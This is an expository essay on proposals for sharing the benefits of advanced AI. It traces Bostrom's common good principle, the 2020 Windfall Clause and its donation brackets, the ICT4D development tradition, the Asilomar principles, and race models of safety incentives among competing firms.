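# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI: how the windfall and digital-development traditions met in 2023

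## Two traditions and the question they shared

In the debate over artificial intelligence, benefit sharing means passing on gains from AI to people or states that did not develop it. The gains can be money, access to a system, computing power or skills. The proposals below mostly concern advanced AI, which Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* as highly capable, general-purpose systems.

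Very different arrangements fit that definition. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise, well in advance, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a size that no company had known. In 2023, Ho and colleagues sketched a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or build advanced systems and distribute them. They also suggested, marking the idea as more speculative, that countries could get access to the technology in return for accepting rules such as stricter regulation at home or limits on military AI.

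Under the Windfall Clause, a company donates money, while through the Collaborative, a group of states provides access in exchange for compliance. Both plans were presented as ways to make AI benefit humanity at large.

The question of who the benefits of advanced technology belong to is older than AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) raise it in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, beginning with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company filed an open patent so that every other manufacturer could use the design for free. In each case, whoever held the invention decided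 whether to share it. Two groups of writers, working mostly in separate institutions and with different disasters in mind, asked how digital technology could reach everyone more reliably than it would if its owners alone decided.

### The windfall tradition

One of these groups, called the "windfall tradition" here because it has no settled name, runs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to the Windfall Clause. It starts from the idea of superintelligence, which Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Bostrom thought the first such system might well have no rival, in which case it could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. A great deal would then depend on whom it served, and its builders might give it the goal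 of serving only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. Bostrom later proposed the opposite as a norm, the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

O'Keefe and colleagues worried about market power, whereas the earlier fear had been of a machine. They thought it plausible that AI would leave a few firms with very large shares of the markets that mattered, because a small number already had exceptional access to research talent, data and computing power. If machines could also replace most human labour, income would shift from workers to owners. Wealth on that scale would bring political and cultural power, perhaps for a long time. They did not predict any of this. They called a windfall of the relevant size "unlikely, but not implausible", and wanted a promise in place in case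 it came.

The connection between Bostrom and the Clause is well documented. The 2020 report had six authors, all from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, directed by Bostrom. Two of them, Dafoe and Flynn, also joined Bostrom in writing *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, which set out considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. O'Keefe (2019), in a talk also titled *The Windfall Clause*, presented the project as a way to put the common good principle into practice. The report also had ties to OpenAI, which was among the funders and whose address the lead author gave for correspondence.

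Much of this work developed alongside longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute's *What is longtermism?* puts the horizon at many thousands of years or more. The term came into use only after 2017, so it applies to Bostrom's 2003 paper only in hindsight, and a good part of the Windfall Clause report deals with unemployment and inequality, which people can worry about without being longtermists. But one argument does use longtermist reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that shareholders should discount a payment that might fall due decades from now, as they would any distant debt. The harm from a permanently entrenched elite does not shrink in the same way, because nearly all of it lies in the far future whether the elite forms early or late. So a promise that looks cheap to the firm can still look valuable to everyone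 else.

### Digital development

The other group was concerned with people who were already poor. Digital development, also known by its older name, ICT for development (ICT4D), is the use of information and communication technology to reduce poverty. According to Walsham's *ICT4D Research*, scholars have studied the subject since the mid-1980s. Computers had reached developing countries well before then (the first went to a statistics institute in Kolkata in 1956), but they served government offices and, later, large firms.

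According to *The ICT4D 2.0 Manifesto* (Heeks, 2009), the internet became generally available in the 1990s, at about the time when governments were looking for concrete targets on world poverty. They formalised those targets in 2000 as the Millennium Development Goals. Aid organisations needed a use for the internet and a means of meeting the targets. The World Bank devoted its 1998 World Development Report to knowledge and information, the G8 countries set up a task force on digital opportunity, and the United Nations held two summits on the information society, in 2003 and 2005. International development organisations and charities ran most of the projects, and scholars such as Richard Heeks at the University of Manchester tried to work out whether the projects did any good.

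(Heeks has since given "digital development" a narrower sense. In *Examining “Digital Development”*, Heeks uses it for an emerging phase in which digital technology becomes the platform for development as a whole, where ICT4D had treated it as one tool among others. That matters for the history of the field. It matters much less for the question of who owes what to whom, and one name can cover both phases here.)

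Writers in this tradition feared exclusion. Heeks wrote that as economic, social and political life became digital, "those without ICTs will be increasingly excluded". This could happen without any breakthrough, simply as ordinary computers spread to people who could pay for them. In 2009, fewer than one African village in 200 had an internet link through a PC. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that two billion people still lack internet access and that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day.

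People in this field also worked to much shorter deadlines. The Millennium Development Goals ran to 2015, when UN members replaced them with the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a set of 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030, a few of which deal with access to technology. *Transforming our world*, the document that announced the SDGs, includes the pledge that "no one will be left behind". Donors wanted results in less than fifteen years, and Heeks blames the hurry for some poor choices. Agencies looked for something they could install quickly and show as a result, and they settled on the telecentre, a room with a few online computers, copied from rural Europe and North America. Heeks sums up that first decade as "failure, restriction, and anecdote": many projects did not last, those that did reached few people, and the evidence for their success came largely from those running them.

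The two traditions approached poverty differently. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could eliminate it, along with disease. Heeks had to explain why a village should get a computer when the same money could pay for a tubewell. The windfall writers did consider poor countries. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that automation would close off the usual route out of poverty, through cheap labour and industrialisation. But they were planning for a fortune that did not yet exist, while the development writers had years of failed projects to learn from and knew by 2009 that equipment could be delivered without doing anyone much good.

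### Six questions for every case

Nearly everyone in this debate says that AI should benefit all of humanity, so it is more useful to compare proposals by their terms, which differ more than their stated aims. Six questions help identify those differences. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which saves the country's oil income, is a convenient example to apply them to. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the fund, which held over $1 trillion when they wrote, as a precedent for their scheme.

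| Question | Norway's oil fund |
|---|---|
| Whom does the arrangement bind? | The Norwegian state |
| What triggers the duty? | Oil and gas income, as it comes in; there is no threshold |
| What changes hands? | Money, which the fund invests and the government draws on for its budget |
| Who receives it? | Norway's present and future generations |
| For what reason? | Oil wealth should also benefit people born after the oil has gone |
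| Who enforces it? | Norway's parliament, which passed the law and can amend it |

The fund shares enormous wealth across generations, but no foreigner has a claim on any of it. As the last row shows, the state that owes the duty also polices it. That works tolerably well in a stable democracy, but it is less reassuring when the duty falls on a firm whose profits equal 1% of the world economy, or on a state that controls the most powerful AI and would rather not share it.

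Benefit-sharing schemes may transfer money, access, machines or training, but they seldom transfer control. O'Keefe and colleagues say they largely avoid the question of who ought to control advanced AI and focus on who ought to benefit from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar distinction between a claim to benefit from a technology and a right to a say in how it is governed. So a scheme could do well on every row of the table and still leave all the important decisions about AI with the company or government that built it.

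The reason for sharing has practical consequences, though it may look like the most academic of the six questions. One possible reason is that people have a right to the benefits of technology. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, from 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Such a right belongs to individuals, who keep it even if their government refuses to sign a treaty on AI. Another possible reason is that sharing is an incentive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats the distribution of AI resources and technology as a way to draw in states far from the frontier of AI development, although it acknowledges that benefit sharing matters for other reasons too. An incentive only works if those who refuse the terms go without, so the person who loses out may be a farmer or a patient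 who had no part in the refusal.

### What would count as convergence

By 2023 some proposals dealt with poor countries and dangerous AI in the same few pages. This alone doesn't show that the two traditions had converged, because people can arrive at similar ideas separately or take them from a common source. Someone who writes that technology should benefit all of humanity may have taken the idea from the Universal Declaration, or from no particular source, without having read Bostrom or Heeks. Similar slogans are therefore weak evidence of convergence, and four other kinds of evidence would be stronger.

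Shared authors are the easiest connection to find. Allan Dafoe, for example, co-wrote the Windfall Clause report in 2020, moved from Oxford to Google DeepMind, and co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues in 2023. He could have carried ideas from one to the other, but shared authorship does not prove that he did. He also links the 2023 paper only to the windfall tradition.

The 51 references in the 2023 paper include a study of AI and the SDGs and another, which Dafoe co-wrote, on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They include neither the Windfall Clause nor anything by Bostrom. Dafoe had helped write the Clause, so the omission could not have been due to ignorance. The authors may have thought a promise by firms was irrelevant to a paper about international institutions, or they may have had no room. A missing citation is weak evidence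 against influence, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the influence was direct.

Borrowed institutional models are harder to dismiss as evidence of influence, because an author has to choose them. For their Collaborative, Ho and colleagues point to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, both from the world of aid. They also point to the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That model comes from arms control, so the plan may draw on a third tradition as well as these two. Borrowing could also happen before 2023 and in the other direction. One of the three ways that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched for spending a windfall was an "AI for Good Fund", which would pay for AI projects that support the SDGs.

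The strongest evidence would be specific terms that appear in proposals from both sides. If a plan for states contained a profit threshold, or a schedule of payments that rose with a country's gains from AI, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The six questions can be used to look for such terms, one row at a time. The answers could also be evidence against convergence. A 2023 plan that repeated the windfall tradition's aim of benefiting all humanity, but changed who pays, when they pay and what they hand over, would have inherited little from that tradition beyond the aim.

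## Bostrom's common good principle, 2003 to 2018

In 2003, Bostrom asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligence. His answer was philanthropy toward all humans, at least, and probably toward many other creatures. He was not considering profits or companies.

Bostrom left open how a superintelligence should divide its help among people. If the benefits were vast, he reasoned, even a tiny share could give someone a very long and very good life, so it would matter less to "haggle over the detailed distribution pattern" than to make sure that everyone got something. Suppose a superintelligence could produce a million times what it takes to keep everyone in comfort. One person could take 99.9999% of it and still leave enough for everyone else to live comfortably, but taking all of it would leave the others with nothing.

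In this early version, the machine itself would guarantee everyone's share, without a contract or a court, once its builders had chosen the right goal for it. Bostrom argued that a machine that wanted to help people would not turn itself into one that didn't, because it would foresee that people would then get less help. All the danger therefore lay in the builders' choice of goal, and in 2003 he proposed nothing to bind them.

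### A norm and an example

Bostrom took up that problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered a joint international project, which might have to isolate its scientists and let them communicate with the rest of the world only through one vetted channel. But governments were unlikely to agree to one before they took superintelligence seriously, and a joint project might bring superintelligence about sooner, before anybody knew how to control it. For the time being, he wanted something that required no formal agreement and would not speed up the research.

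His answer, on page 254, was the common good principle, a moral norm under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity and "widely shared ethical ideals". An endnote extends the concern to animals and digital minds. It also leaves room for private property after superintelligence, as long as people choose the system of ownership for everyone's benefit. Bostrom hoped that responsible individuals and organisations would adopt the norm voluntarily, and that governments would later write it into laws and treaties. He admitted that the wording was vague and that somebody would eventually have to turn it into requirements outsiders could verify.

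He gave one example of what a more exact version might look like, and called it a "windfall clause". A firm would distribute its profits in the ordinary way up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, which was between 1% and 2% of what the world economy then produced. Anything above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, in equal shares or by some other universal moral standard. (The contract design of 2020 grew out of this example.)

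In the same paragraph, Bostrom applied the idea to states. Governments could agree that if any country's GDP exceeded some very high fraction of the world's, say 90%, everyone would share the excess equally. The windfall tradition therefore had a threshold-based proposal for states nine years before the 2023 plans for international institutions.

The clause was very undemanding. A country with 4% of the world's people and 89% of its output would owe nothing, although its average citizen would have nearly 200 times the income of the average person elsewhere. Bostrom offered the 90% threshold only as an illustration, and he suggested in an endnote that a per-capita threshold might work better. Still, a state could take nearly 90% of the world economy before it had to share, whereas a company would start sharing at a percent or two.

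### Why a winner might agree in advance

Bostrom's case for early agreement rests on several reasons, which are worth separating because they do not fail in the same circumstances.

In 2014 nobody knew which project would reach superintelligence first, and Bostrom wanted firms to commit while that was still true. Suppose a firm has one chance in 10,000 of ever earning $5 trillion a year. Under the clause it would owe $4 trillion of that, but the expected cost is only $400 million a year, and less after discounting for the delay. Managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities, which is why Bostrom called the promise "substantially costless". If the firm's chance rises to one in ten, the expected cost rises to $400 billion a year, and its managers will no longer ignore it. The odds were also never equal across firms. A carmaker could sign easily, but the promises that mattered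 were those of firms with a real prospect of having to pay.

Ignorance alone would not persuade a gambler to share, so Bostrom also needed people to prefer a safe share to a long shot. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every person alive. He thought most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, because extra galaxies after the first would add little to their lives. Agreeing to share is then a kind of insurance, in which everyone gives up a small chance of owning nearly everything to avoid a large chance of owning nothing.

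Bostrom himself listed exceptions. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy lives would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. People who care about rank can't all come first, however much wealth there is. And wealth might one day buy things it can't buy now. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but a digital mind with a thousand times the computing power might experience a thousand times as much life. Even then, Bostrom guessed, most people would choose a certain 2,000 extra years over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000. The exception for rank looks the most serious once governments are involved, because a country that is content with a modest share of the world's goods may still be unwilling to accept a modest share of the world's military power.

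Bostrom also argued from fairness, which does not depend on anyone's appetite for risk. Whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on the planet in danger, including people who never agreed to it, so everyone should also get part of the gain. This seems right as far as it goes, but it fits the windfall clause badly. The people put in danger have the same complaint however large the profits are, yet a firm could expose the whole world to a serious risk, earn $900 billion a year from the result and owe nothing under the clause.

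Finally, Bostrom expected sharing to make a race less dangerous. In his simple model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows its progress. If the teams are equally capable, the least careful one wins, so in equilibrium none of them puts any effort into safety. A team that expects to lose everything by coming second will take almost any risk to win. If the teams would share in the benefits whoever won, they would have less to lose by being careful.

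The model leaves out some of the reasons a team might invest in safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that a winner also has to live with the system it has built. A team that neglects safety altogether may win a worthless world, so it would often accept a lower chance of winning a better one. In the same notes, the researcher Miles Brundage doubts that safety and speed conflict as directly as the model assumes, since customers might reward careful firms and some safety work might improve the product. These objections suggest that racing teams would still spend too little on safety, though perhaps more than nothing. A windfall clause would only partly reduce the incentive to race, because the winner would keep the first trillion dollars a year and whatever power the system gave it.

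### Once the leader is visible

Bostrom saw that the argument from ignorance would weaken as advanced AI came closer, because it would be clearer who was ahead and harder to persuade the frontrunner that sharing was in its own interest. His race model gives another reason to act early. In it, teams that know one another's strength take extra risks when they are closely matched, and on average more information makes the race more dangerous.

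Parties are more likely to sign a commitment early, but someone still has to keep it after the uncertainty has gone. One member of the reading group, commenting on *Superintelligence 28*, expected everyone to favour the common good principle until they gained an advantage, and then to refuse to share it, least of all with enemies. The commenter saw hope only in projects so closely intertwined that no partner could cheat and keep the gains for itself.

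That may be too bleak about human nature, but it identifies the weak point. A leader that is sure of winning no longer needs insurance against losing, nor does it need to calm a race it has won. Its remaining reasons to share are fairness and the fact that a very rich winner would hardly miss what it gave away. Those are decent reasons, but only for someone who already wants to do right. Bostrom's remedy was to adopt the norm early, so that it might be well entrenched, perhaps even law, by the time anybody wanted to break it. He called the guarantee valuable "insofar as the commitments could be trusted", but did not explain who would make a company or a state with a superintelligence honour them.

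### Asilomar and the OpenAI Charter

Bostrom's norm did spread. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The last is almost the same as Bostrom's, but adds that superintelligence should serve everyone "rather than one state or organization". GeekWire reported that over 800 supporters had signed the list, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

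Two other Asilomar principles covered AI in general. Under the Shared Benefit principle, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and under the Shared Prosperity principle, the wealth that AI creates should reach all of humanity. The signatories adopted Bostrom's aim but not his example, since they set no ceiling on profits and did not say who would pay whom.

Conn (2018) collected reactions to the Shared Benefit principle in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene defended the principle with a version of Bostrom's argument from ignorance. He said people were declaring that AI was not a private good "before we know who really has it". Greene thought a person, a company or a nation might get it first, and wanted the principle to apply in each case. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at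 the engineering association IEEE, wanted it to apply regardless of what people could afford, so that developing countries would benefit too. People in digital development had a similar concern, although Havens did not suggest how to extend the benefits to those countries.

The philosopher Patrick Lin was warier, telling Conn that a rule about benefiting as many people as possible could justify severe harm to a few if enough others gained. This objection works against the Asilomar wording but much less well against Bostrom, who wanted every person to receive a share. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* warns that "sharing" could mean subsistence payments for people who have lost their jobs and enormous wealth for others. Bostrom's 2003 argument permits that kind of inequality, provided that the smallest share is large enough for a good life.

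OpenAI went a step further in April 2018 by making promises about its own conduct. In its Charter, the company promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would unduly concentrate power. It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if another project with similar values and enough concern for safety came close to building such systems first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

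That last promise is unusual because it takes effect only once a leader is visible, when Bostrom's argument no longer applies because it depends on not knowing who will lead. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and the Charter gave outsiders no way to enforce any of this. It also didn't specify a sum of money. OpenAI set a figure only in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns.

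### Compensation, and a very rich state

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn gave the fullest account of who should get what in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). This was the published version of their *Policy Desiderata* paper, which they first drafted in 2016 and had largely settled by 2018. They tried not to take sides between political views, and asked how the prospect of superintelligence should shift a person's opinions, whatever those were to begin with. For example, someone who thinks governments should do little for the poor today might reasonably want them to do more if it cost almost nothing.

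They went well beyond the few lines on fairness in Bostrom's book. They wrote that a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she should get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalised this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm because the victims may be dead or those responsible may be unable to pay. They also cautioned that charging innovators for every risk they create, without crediting them for the good they do to strangers, could discourage useful experiments. They did not say how large a commensurate share would be, and it is hard to see how anyone could when experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk.

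Bostrom and colleagues also extended the insurance argument from wealth to power. They suggested that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. It follows that people should keep some guaranteed rights or influence as well as receive money. They conceded that the veil of ignorance was already thinner in some places than in others, because some locations were less likely to produce advanced AI.

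They also valued continuity, meaning limits on both the concentration of wealth and sudden changes in who is rich and who is poor. Stable institutions would help people keep bargains made under uncertainty. But continuity is worth more to people who are comfortable now, and the authors acknowledged in a footnote that a random swap of fortunes would, disruption aside, benefit the poor on average.

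Bostrom and colleagues revived the old point about haggling under the name "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They argued that in a world of extreme plenty, raising the average level of generosity would matter less than making sure it was not zero. They imagined giving every person $40,000 a year out of 5% of the world's output. For 7.6 billion people that comes to $304 trillion, which requires an economy of about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times the size of the real one in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries. The economy would have to double about six times to reach that size. Output per person had doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. But Bostrom and colleagues cited an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that after human-level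 AI the economy might double every year or even every month.

Their other example concerned a state. If one country became so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it would be crucial that it gave 0.1% rather than nothing, but whether it gave 1% or 10% might hardly matter. The example assumes enormous wealth. In 2017, 0.1% of the whole world's output was about $11 a person. Even in the $6 quadrillion economy it would be only $800, so people would still have good reason to haggle over the percentage for a long time after AI had made the world rich.

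This rich state gives much sooner than the 90% clause of 2014 would require, but it gives out of generosity, without having signed anything. Bostrom and colleagues did not say who would make it pay, and they attached no conditions to the benefit. The girl in Azerbaijan bore the risk, so she has a claim whatever her government does.

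## The Windfall Clause of 2020

O'Keefe and colleagues turned Bostrom's one-paragraph suggestion into the outline of a contract. As a rough guide, they defined a windfall as annual company profits of at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Signing would be voluntary, but a company that signed would owe the donation to a separate body, the distributor. The distributor would spend the money or pass it on, and could sue if the company didn't pay.

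"The Windfall Clause" defined a "firm" as any entity that builds or uses AI capable of earning such profits, or tries to, and listed universities and nations among the possibilities. It focused almost entirely on companies because they led the field and their directors have duties to shareholders that might forbid so large a gift. The paper noted that a signatory that was not a for-profit company would need some measure other than profit, but it did not suggest one.

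### Why directors could sign

Most of the legal analysis concerns Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Directors there may give company money to charity if the gift serves the company and is reasonable in size. Judges have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. A windfall payment could be well above that limit.

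O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year it granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 and made over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. Shareholders would also have only about three years from the signing to sue, so their right to object would probably lapse long before a large payment fell due.

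A footnote raises the possibility that directors might act lawfully in signing the contract but breach their duty by honouring it. The authors expect courts to uphold the contract, since directors regularly make reasonable bets that turn out badly, but they admit that a judge could depart from precedent over a contract this unusual.

### What a signatory would owe

The "windfall function" sets how much a firm owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues gave an illustrative version in which each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax.

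| Annual profit before tax, as a share of GWP | Share of that slice the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the OECD expected gross world product to be $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Bostrom's example of a trillion-dollar ceiling would take $4 trillion from the same firm, about eight times as much.

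"The Windfall Clause" gives reasons for this more gradual increase. A firm should always be better off earning more, or it will hide profits or waste them, and if its obligation were due to jump suddenly, it would know exactly when to start looking for a way out. The 1% bracket costs about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. It is included partly so that firms can practice paying, and partly because a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound.

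In 2018, a company would have owed money under the clause only if its profit exceeded about $86 billion. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm to exceed that threshold. It earned $111 billion and would have owed about $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion and would have needed 44% more profit to owe anything. *The Windfall Clause* found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

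These thresholds move with the world economy. At a gross world product of $100 trillion, a company with a pre-tax profit of $150 billion would owe 1% of the profit above $100 billion, or $500 million, and the 20% rate would begin only at $1 trillion. A technology company can therefore enter the second bracket, and owe a small sum relative to its profit, while still far short of a windfall.

To estimate the cost of signing the clause, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then paying $488.12 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1, which over four decades raises the figure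 to about $1.1 billion. A large company could afford either amount, because it covers the whole commitment rather than a single year of it.

### Three ways to spend a windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues left open whether the money should go to countries in equal shares, to people in equal shares, or to the poorest first. They outlined three possible distributors, each with a different way of handling the problem of giving one body several hundred billion dollars a year.

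The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would pay for whatever did the most for human welfare per dollar. Most of its rules are there to stop somebody from capturing it. The managers would come from different countries, vote anonymously and have no power to approve grants that mainly benefited their own nation. Since usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity, and has little reason to, the fund's charter would give an outside party the right to do so. (The idea comes from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne.)

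The Windfall Trust would hold the money in equal shares for every living person, or perhaps every adult. It could hand out cash or invest for later generations. It could even offer to buy the firm, which would return some of the money to the investors who had given it up. "The Windfall Clause" defers the question of how to run a trust when billions of beneficiaries could, in principle, hold the trustees to account.

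The proposed AI for Good Fund linked the windfall tradition to the development agenda before 2023. O'Keefe and colleagues took the name from existing proposals to use AI for humanitarian ends, and cited the UN Secretary-General's 2018 strategy on new technologies, which called for such an approach. An Oversight Body would divide the money among teams, or "pods", that used AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals. Each pod would work in a field such as health or infrastructure rather than on a single goal, because the goals on poverty, hunger and health overlap so much. It could hire researchers, pay for computing power and create training data. It could also help countries and localities develop the capacity to use what it produced, a step that people in digital development had learned to include. Development experts would sit on the Oversight Body alongside governments, AI firms and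 elected representatives.

This was a real link between the two traditions, but the SDGs affect only how the money is spent, not who pays or when. They supply a list of purposes that governments have already agreed on, and "The Windfall Clause" counts that agreement as the fund's main protection against interference. The goals run to 2030 and the paper's worked example pays out in 2060, so a footnote lets the fund move on to other shared aims, such as those in human rights and environmental treaties.

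### Getting out of the contract

A firm that owed a large sum under the Clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, or simply win every case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

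*The Windfall Clause* treats quieter forms of evasion as less of a concern. If a firm moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the profits of the whole group. If it quickly paid the money out as dividends, it would break the law, because a company must allow for its debts first. Selling the AI to a company that had not signed the clause would not help much either. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion to its owner, of which shareholders would keep $1 trillion after the donation. The sale price counts as profit, so shareholders gain nothing unless the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, and then the distributor gets more as well.

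In a critique written in 2020 and later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a company could vastly outspend the clause's drafters to escape it. Leike imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profit and a clause that took $10 trillion of it. The company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. If the drafters had spent $10 million on the wording, an extravagant sum for a contract that might never matter, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike found no precedent close to that ratio. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that they had not had a fair trial.

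Leike's clause is much harsher than the one in the report. But at 2018 levels of GWP, the report's illustrative function would still take about $2.8 trillion from that company, giving it ample reason to hire lawyers. A reader of the critique replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since another trillion dollars buys very little after the best lawyers have examined all the evidence. That is probably right about a trial, but in the years before one, a company can rearrange itself around the clause's wording, much as Leike says the big internet companies do with tax.

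Nobody has settled how well the Clause would hold up outside Delaware. The series that includes *England & Wales & Windfalls* was meant to test this in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

### Reasons to sign

O'Keefe and colleagues thought the goodwill a company earned by signing the clause could offset the cost. For example, employees might accept lower wages to work for a company they admired. In one study the paper cites, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. These benefits would begin immediately, while the cost was decades away and might never arise.

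But as in Bostrom's version, the firms most likely to owe money have the least reason to sign. *The Windfall Clause* accepts this and concludes that a signature need not alarm anyone about the signatory's ambitions. It calls the project time-sensitive for the same reason.

*The Windfall Clause* also suggests that the Clause might protect firms from nationalisation. If a government seized a company that had pledged to share its profits with the world, it would anger every other country that expected a share. But the paper acknowledges that signing might draw a government's attention to a company worth seizing. The paper's most interesting precedent is Union Minière, a Belgian company that made so much from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between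 $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down, because accepting would have shown people how large the profits were.

Investors might be harder to persuade than governments. Commenting on *FHI Report*, the online announcement of the Clause, a writer known as Larks argued that the Clause would discourage worthwhile investment. A project that returned 20% before tax would return only 5% after corporate tax of about 25% and a donation of 50%. Larks used the top donation rate, which applies only when one firm earns more than a tenth of the world's output. At the 20% rate, the project would return 11%, which could still be low enough to stop some projects. O'Keefe accepted that the Clause would reduce innovation somewhat but said that the benefits probably outweighed this.

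The report had suggested that firms could pay in shares, so that new investors would not have to bear the burden of the Clause. A commenter who had worked as an equity analyst pointed out that a start-up could easily exploit an exemption for new shares. Its founders could sign the Clause early, raise money and pay staff in exempt shares until the shares subject to the Clause were only 1% of the company, then buy those back. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured issuing a special class of very low-ranking shares at the time of signing and holding them in trust.

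Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by taxing the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that elected governments have a better claim to decide how to spend it. But they objected that a national tax mostly benefits the country that levies it, and the companies would probably be based in countries that were already rich. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a fair global tax to replace the Clause if governments ever agreed on one. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects instead to the timing, and argues for spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI early, so that there is less inequality to correct later.

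### The effect on a race

The report presented the Clause mainly as a remedy for inequality. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make AI development safer. They started from the race model that Bostrom had helped to build and let the competing firms sign the Clause if they chose.

In the model, each firm has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The value of a safe victory to the losers depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, if they don't mind losing, to 1, if losing is as bad as a disaster. When the firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety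 level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is one half.

Bova and colleagues added the share of the prize that the winner must donate and a "donation enmity", which measures, on the same scale, how firms feel about the causes that receive the donation. Donations calm the race by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, as Bostrom expected sharing to do. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the calmer race without agreeing to donate.

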